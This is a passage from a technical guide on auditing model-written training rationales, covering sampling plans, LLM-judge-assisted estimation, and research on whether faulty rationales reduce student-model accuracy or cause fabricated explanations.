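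Finally, the teacher in the full run may not be the one from the pilot. Providers update their models, and a project may switch to a cheaper one. For Mihaila and colleagues, the choice of model hardly mattered on SST-2, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.69 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.68. But on CoLA they scored 0.81 and 0.63, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.37. Mihaila and colleagues also name Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main text as the model that wrote the rationales, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the appendix, so readers can't be sure which one the calibration applies to. A project can avoid these problems by requesting a dated model version, storing its name with every rationale and repeating the pilot after any change. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the project can rerun the same 50 items every day of the full run and have people read the rationales that change.

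### Reading fewer items

Sequential sampling saves reading time when the data is clearly good or clearly bad. Readers check one rationale at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the data. With the limits chosen above and a 5% risk of error in each direction, the standard test accepts the data after 103 rationales without a fault. Each fault postpones acceptance by about 56 rationales. The test rejects the data if, for example, the first 65 rationales contain three faults. If the data has been neither accepted nor rejected after 300 rationales, the fixed limit of five faults applies, although this cap slightly changes the risks of error.

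Klie and colleagues simulated such tests on datasets whose errors were already known. In one dataset of labelled names, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error, more than twice the 3% that their strict setting treats as unacceptable. The sequential test needed 92 sentences on average to reject it, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. The difference was smaller for film reviews with a 2.0% error rate, which lies between the strict setting's two limits (462 against 682). Without a cap, the sequential test can need more reviews than a fixed sample. Under a more relaxed setting, it needed 620 on average without a cap and 155 with one, compared with 305 for a fixed sample.

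A sequential test yields a decision but not a reliable defect rate, because when readers stop depends on what they have found. It therefore suits the pilot or batches within the full run. If the team wants to publish a defect rate, readers should read all 300 in the final audit.

Judge scores can also reduce the reading. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a judge score all N items and people read a random n of them. The judge's scores predict the human verdicts for the unread items, and the items that people read correct those predictions. The precision is the same as that of n* human readings without a judge when

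$$\frac{N}{n^{*}}-1=(1-R^2)\left(\frac{N}{n}-1\right)$$

where R² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's scores predict. If R² is 0.70 and the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human readings do the work of 200. Scoring more items can never bring the number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this case.

If the judge only flags or passes each item, the method finds the defect rate separately for flagged and passed items and weights each rate by that group's share of the full set. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 40,000 rationales, and people read a random 200. By chance, the sample contains 22 flagged rationales, 11 of them faulty, and 178 passed ones, 3 of them faulty. The raw defect rate is 7%. The weighted rate is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1.7%, or about 5.6%. It is lower because flagged rationales make up 11% of the sample but only 8% of the full set.

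Choi and colleagues studied the alternative described earlier, which uses human labels only to correct the judge's count for misses and false alarms. They tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model on each of two benchmarks. The judge reduced the number of human labels in 6 pairings on one benchmark and in none on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. In the notation used earlier for sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), their efficiency ratio is

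$$\eta=\frac{d(1-d)\,(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}{\left[d\sqrt{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}+(1-d)\sqrt{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}\right]^2}$$

and the judge saves labels only if η is above 1.

The judge assumed for the claims dataset has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%. At a defect rate of 5.6%, that gives an η of about 0.6, so correcting the judge's count would take 1.6 times as many human labels as reading at random. Its R² is about 0.36, so under Kim's method about 190 human readings would match 300 without the judge. Using the judge to improve the estimate from a random human sample therefore makes more sense here than measuring the judge and relying on its count. The saving is uncertain because R² has to come from a pilot, and a pilot that finds only three faults can't measure it well.

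The advantage disappears in the final audit if the same judge was already used as the filter. Every remaining rationale has passed, so the verdict can't help predict which ones still have faults. The judge's confidence may still help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts items into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence and allocates human labels among the groups according to the estimated uncertainty in each.

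### The final audit

Suppose the project drops the 3,200 rationales that its judge flagged, which leaves 36,800. People read a random sample of 300 of these and find 4 with a fault. That is within the limit of five, so the data passes.

The defect rate in the sample is 1.3%, with an exact interval of about 0.4% to 3.4%, or 130 to 1,240 rationales. This is consistent with the 1.5% predicted from the judge's assumed error rates. If readers catch only 70% of faults, the estimate rises to 1.9% and the interval to 0.5% to 4.8%. Even that is optimistic, because the 70% is itself an estimate. If it came from 28 catches among 40 planted faults, readers' true catch rate could be as low as 53%. The upper end of the interval would then be 6.3%, above the rate that the project had said it would refuse. Planting more faults would resolve this uncertainty with less work than reading many more rationales.

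The defect rate was 3% in the pilot and 1.3% after filtering, but the samples are too small to show that filtering lowered it. If filtering had made no difference, a gap at least this unusual would still occur more than a third of the time. To measure the filter's effect, people also need to read some of the rationales it removed, without knowing which those are. That would show how many of the removed rationales were sound.

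A report on the audit could read as follows.

The teacher wrote rationales for 40,000 items, and the project removed the 3,200 that a judge flagged. Two people independently read a random 300 of the remaining 36,800 and compared every statement with its passage. They found at least one unsupported or contradicted statement in 4 rationales (1.3%; exact 95% interval 0.4% to 3.4%). The readers caught 28 of 40 planted faults. Correcting for this catch rate gives a defect rate of 1.9% (0.5% to 4.8%, not counting uncertainty in the catch rate). Before this audit, its first, the project had decided to reject the data if readers found more than five faults.

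The report should also give the teacher model's exact version, the prompt, the rule on background knowledge, and the number of items lost at each stage, broken down by label and source.

A bad dataset will eventually pass an audit if the project keeps drawing new samples. Data with a 5% defect rate passes a single audit 4.8% of the time, but has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. Deleting the four faulty rationales found in the sample doesn't make the data clean either, since at the sample's defect rate nearly 490 others remain. After a failed audit, the project has to change the prompt or the filter, apply the change to the whole dataset and then draw a new sample.

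## Whether faulty rationales harm the model trained on them

A dataset that passes its audit still contains faults. In the invented claims dataset, the corrected defect rate of 1.9% leaves about 700 faulty rationales among the remaining 36,800. Training on them could make the student answer less accurately or write unsupported explanations of its own. Most of the experiments below measure only accuracy, and in several of them faults lowered it surprisingly little.

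### Faults that cost little accuracy

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two numbers in company documents refer to the same fact, such as a count of treasury shares that appears in both a table and a paragraph. They had 10,000 examples with human rationales and 100,000 with labels only. They first fine-tuned the model on the rationales, then used reinforcement learning on the label-only examples, rewarding correct final answers whatever reasons the model gave.

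To test the effect of faults, they cut the set to 1,000 rationales and had GPT-4.1 make a quarter of them wrong while keeping the same sequence of steps. The student trained on this set had a final F1 of 77.7, averaged over two kinds of document, compared with 77.2 for 1,000 sound rationales and 78.4 for all 10,000.

The loss was larger before reinforcement learning. Immediately after fine-tuning, the faulty rationales lowered F1 by about 2 points, and a project that stops there should expect a loss of that size. The final loss was also limited because even the 1,000 sound rationales added only 2.9 points to the 74.3 that reinforcement learning reached without any rationales.

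Pang and colleagues also had a larger Qwen model write 1,000 rationales. The prompt gave the steps of the task and two human-written examples, but not the label. On annual reports, the student trained on these rationales scored 83.6, slightly more than the 83.2 from 10,000 human rationales. But 1,000 human rationales had already given 82.3, so the other 9,000 added little. The instructions made more difference, since rationales taken from a large model's internal reasoning gave only 79.4.

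Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, went further and trained students on chains of thought that all ended in wrong answers. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter student, in percent. MBPP consists of short programming problems, and in Countdown the task is to combine three or four given numbers to make a target number.

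| Solutions used for training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MBPP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17 | 29 | 22 | – |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| Model-written, right answer | 23 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

The student scored higher after training on the wrong solutions than on the human ones in all three tests that had both. But the human solutions are a weak standard of comparison, because training on them gained nothing on MATH-500 over the 17% that the untrained student scored with four worked examples in its prompt. Part of the problem was their style, since the student's score rose to 20% when it trained on the larger model's paraphrases, which kept the same content.

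The comparison between the two model-written rows is more relevant to deciding whether to filter a teacher's output. Training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered scores by 4 points on MATH-500, 3 on MBPP and 20 on Countdown, where every operation has to be exact. It raised the GSM8K score slightly, perhaps because the wrong answers came from the 594 problems on which the teacher sometimes failed, which are probably harder than average.

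A wrong final answer is also a poor sign of bad reasoning. The researchers read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer solutions from each of two teachers. Among the wrong-answer solutions, six from the first teacher and seven from the second had only minor problems. Among the right-answer solutions, four from the first and two from the second were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted some of the possible programmes of courses twice but still reached the correct total of 9.

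To test more serious faults, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with fabricated formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions grew.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
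| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The researchers call the 25% mixture tolerable because a student trained on it still matches one trained on the human solutions. But its accuracy was more than a fifth lower than that of a student trained on the same teacher's right-answer solutions. The student trained only on flawed solutions did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% without any examples.

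Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a log of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find it. Each log entry records a cell that the algorithm added to its list of candidates or finished with, so software can check the log. Models trained on these logs clearly outperformed models trained on paths alone.

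The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze was paired with the log of a search through a different maze. Students trained on the swapped logs still found about as many correct paths as those trained on the right logs, and they did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Filtering out wrong verdicts can also make little difference. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter student learns to judge which of two chatbot responses is better and to explain why. It scored 69.8% after training on 9,000 unfiltered rationales and 70.1% after training on 9,000 whose verdicts matched the recorded labels. (An appendix to the same paper describes unfiltered data as superior, which these figures don't support.)

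That comparison is a weak test of faulty rationales. Between 87% and 90% of the teacher's verdicts were correct before filtering, so the share of correct verdicts differed by only about a tenth between the two training sets. The filter also did not check the reasons given for each verdict, so both sets may have contained equally many invented reasons.

### When rationales lower accuracy

Even rationales that pass a filter can make a student model less accurate than labels alone. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale before its answer, using 20,000 examples from each of 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the recorded answer. Compared with training on labels alone, training on these rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, though it raised accuracy by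 more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets.

The content of the rationales caused the harm. When the researchers replaced each rationale with an equally long run of placeholder tokens, accuracy returned to about the label-only level. They then collected 100 items that the label-only student got right and the student trained on rationales got wrong. The latter's rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and only repeated the problem in 23. In the remaining two, the answer didn't follow from the rationale.

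Some of the rationales that missed the point were reasonable. For example, the student argued that a report of Sun Microsystems postponing a conference was business news, but the recorded label was "science/technology". A student trained only on labels can learn such conventions from examples, while one that argues from general principles may reach a different label.

Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped most on tasks where the label-only student did badly, and fitted a line to the relationship:

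$$\Delta\text{Acc}\approx 0.673-0.803\,\text{Acc}_{\text{label-only}}$$

(The published formula has a plus sign, which would predict gains of more than 100 points. The minus sign matches the trend described in the paper.) The predicted gain disappears when the label-only student reaches about 84%. If a label-only student scored 88% on the claims dataset, the formula would predict a loss of about 3 points from adding rationales. The formula is only a rough guide because it comes from one old model.

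On 12 of the 18 datasets, the student trained with rationales also had confidence closer to its actual accuracy than the label-only student did. The researchers measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that matched the most common answer.

The way a student model learns from rationales matters as much as whether it gets them. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a commercial model explain the correct labels for 34 Chinese datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension and topic classification. They first checked doubtful labels by hand, because wrong ones had led to incoherent rationales. They then trained students of several sizes on the same material in different formats. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks, in percent.

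| Training format | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale as separate tasks, mixed | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks with balanced losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last format beat training on labels alone at every size. It adds the average error on the label to the average error on the rationale, like the loss that Hsieh and colleagues used, with λ set to 1. The other formats average the error over all tokens, so a one-token label with a 99-token rationale gets only 1% of the weight, and the student learns the label poorly.

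The smallest student's accuracy differs by almost 16 points between the worst and best formats, although the rationales came from the same collection. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't prove whether the rationales are sound or faulty.

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results with a different design. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, they added explanations to the input of small classifiers such as BERT, both in training and at test time. On 840 pairs from e-SNLI, model-written explanations raised average accuracy by 8 to 19 points over no explanation, depending on which model wrote them, but accuracy was still 10 to 21 points lower than with human explanations. On 750 health claims, accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher with model-written explanations than with human ones.

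The e-SNLI gap may be a poor measure of explanation quality. Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label, while the e-SNLI crowdworkers could see the label they were explaining and were free to reveal it. The classifiers also took explanations as input and did not generate any. The study therefore measures how much an explanation helps a classifier predict the label, and an invented reason can help a great deal.

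### Why the results differ

Whether faulty rationales harm the student depends largely on the task. In mathematics, the student can work out the answer in its written steps, and it gains a lot from them even if some are bad. Checking a claim against a passage usually takes only one comparison, so a long rationale mainly gives the student more chances to misread something. Shi and colleagues examined cases where a 7-billion-parameter student was right when it answered immediately but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misunderstandings of the text rather than failures of logic.

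Rationales seem to harm larger students less. Writing the rationale first lowered the score of the smallest student in the table by 12 points and that of the largest by 4. The gain from the best format also shrank with size, from 3.6 points to 0.4. When the researchers left reading comprehension out of the training data, adding rationales to the labels raised accuracy on that task from 28.2% to 39.4% for the smallest student, but only from 80.8% to 81.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A current model may therefore gain or lose less than the older students in these experiments.

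The kind of fault also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that chains of thought for multiplication work nearly as well when only the numbers and symbols remain. A false remark in the surrounding words should therefore harm accuracy little, while a wrong intermediate result could harm it a lot. The maze experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because the swapped logs had the wrong intermediate results for their mazes. Perhaps those students could work out the path from the maze itself, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell.

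Faults that form a pattern are probably worse than scattered ones. Generating rationales with the label visible, for example, lowered the student's score on MATH-500 by 16 points, largely because many of the chains stated the answer early. On this evidence, repeating the same bad argument 700 times in the claims dataset might lower accuracy noticeably, while 700 scattered faults probably would not.

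### What the student writes

Accuracy is an even worse measure of the student's explanations. A student trained on labels and rationales as separate tasks can answer without writing a rationale, so its accuracy doesn't show how good its rationales would be. If the student writes its rationale first, accuracy still depends only on the final answer, as a label-agreement filter does, so the repainting story would count as correct.

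In the maze experiment, software could check the students' logs as well as their paths. Students trained on swapped logs kept finding correct paths but consistently wrote invalid logs, so measuring only the accuracy of their paths would not have revealed the fault they had learned.

Even students trained only on correct logs frequently wrote an invalid log before a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, which improved the paths but did not consistently improve the logs, and in some cases made them worse. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended only on the path. In Pang and colleagues' study, the student's answers likewise recovered after reinforcement learning, but F1 doesn't measure whether its reasons did.

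The evidence is less direct for explanations in prose, which are very different from maze logs. The student that invented details of a cat-food review may have learned to do so from its teacher, but Su and colleagues did not measure how often the teacher invented things. Shi and colleagues had people compare explanations from their 7-billion-parameter student with those of the commercial teacher, partly on whether they kept to the evidence in the input. The student did about as well as the teacher. This is encouraging, but such a comparison doesn't count faults, so two models can tie even if both make things up.

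None of these prose experiments varied the share of fabricated statements in the training data and then counted fabrications in the student's output, so they don't show how much of a teacher's fabrication a student copies.

The mathematics of fine-tuning gives some idea of what to expect. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

and the lowest value occurs when the student's distribution of rationales matches the one in the data. Nothing in the bridge passage predicts the word "repainting", so the student can't learn when that particular cause is right. It can learn how often rationales for such passages name a cause. If a share q of them do, a student that fits the data perfectly and samples its output will invent a cause with probability q. If it always picks the likeliest wording, it will tend to invent one rarely when q is small and nearly every time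 when q is well above one half.

The defect rate of the whole dataset can be low even when q is high for some kinds of item. Suppose all 700 faults occur among 1,000 items like the bridge, where the claim gives a cause and the passage doesn't. The defect rate is still 1.9%, but q is 70% for these items, and the student will probably invent causes for most new passages of this kind. If the faults are spread evenly over the dataset, the student may hardly ever invent causes. These figures are illustrative, and real students don't fit their data perfectly. An audit should therefore report both the number of faults it found and where they occurred.

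Fabricated details may also do harm beyond the items they appear in. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), fine-tuned a model on factual questions, some with answers it already knew and some with new answers. The model learned the new answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about things it had known before. The repainting story is also new to a student. But the questions in the study came without a passage to consult, and their answers were true, so the result only suggests that the claims dataset could cause similar harm.

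### A separate test for explanations

If people will read the student's explanations, the project has to test those explanations directly. For the claims dataset, this could start with three students that share the same starting model:

- one trained on labels only;
- one trained on labels and the 36,800 filtered rationales;
- one trained on labels and 36,800 rationales drawn at random from the unfiltered 40,000.

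The two students trained on rationales get the same amount of data, so a difference between them should reflect the filter. All three students need the same settings and several training runs each, because chance can shift accuracy by about a point.

The label-only student is the baseline for accuracy, but it may have lost the ability to explain anything. For an explanation baseline, the project can prompt the untrained starting model to explain each of the student's verdicts. These verdicts and explanations together show what readers would get without any explanation data.

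The test needs perhaps 1,000 new items from passages that none of the students has seen. Two people should check every label, because otherwise a student that has learned to justify wrong labels would get credit for it. The project then draws 300 of the items at random and collects each student's explanations of them. Readers check each statement in the explanations, as they did with the teacher's rationales, without knowing which student wrote them.

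The results might look like this. (All the figures are invented.)

| Student | Accuracy on 1,000 items | Explanations with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only, explained by the starting model | 88.0% | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Trained on unfiltered rationales | 90.2% | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Trained on filtered rationales | 90.0% | 15 of 300 (5%) |

The two students trained on rationales differ in accuracy by only two items in 1,000, but the one trained on unfiltered rationales writes three times as many faulty explanations as the other. Its answers are more accurate than the baseline's, but its explanations are faulty more often, by 7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 12). A project that checked only accuracy might drop the filter to save money and miss the increase in faulty explanations.

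Researchers should report the rate of faulty explanations separately for right and wrong answers. A wrong answer can't have a sound explanation, so a more accurate student model will have fewer faulty explanations simply because it gives fewer wrong answers. The rate among right answers shows whether the student supports what it says when it is right, which is when readers have the least reason to suspect a problem.

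A random sample may contain few items like the bridge example, so the project should add some in pairs. One version of the passage reads "The bridge closed for repairs in 2014", and the other reads "The bridge closed in 2014 for repairs to flood damage". Both are paired with the claim that the bridge closed in 2014 because of flood damage. A good student labels the claim "not supported" for the first passage and "supported" for the second, and cites the flood damage only for the second. If a student gets both labels right but its rationale for the first passage gives repainting as the reason for the closure, it has learned to fabricate details as well as to label claims.
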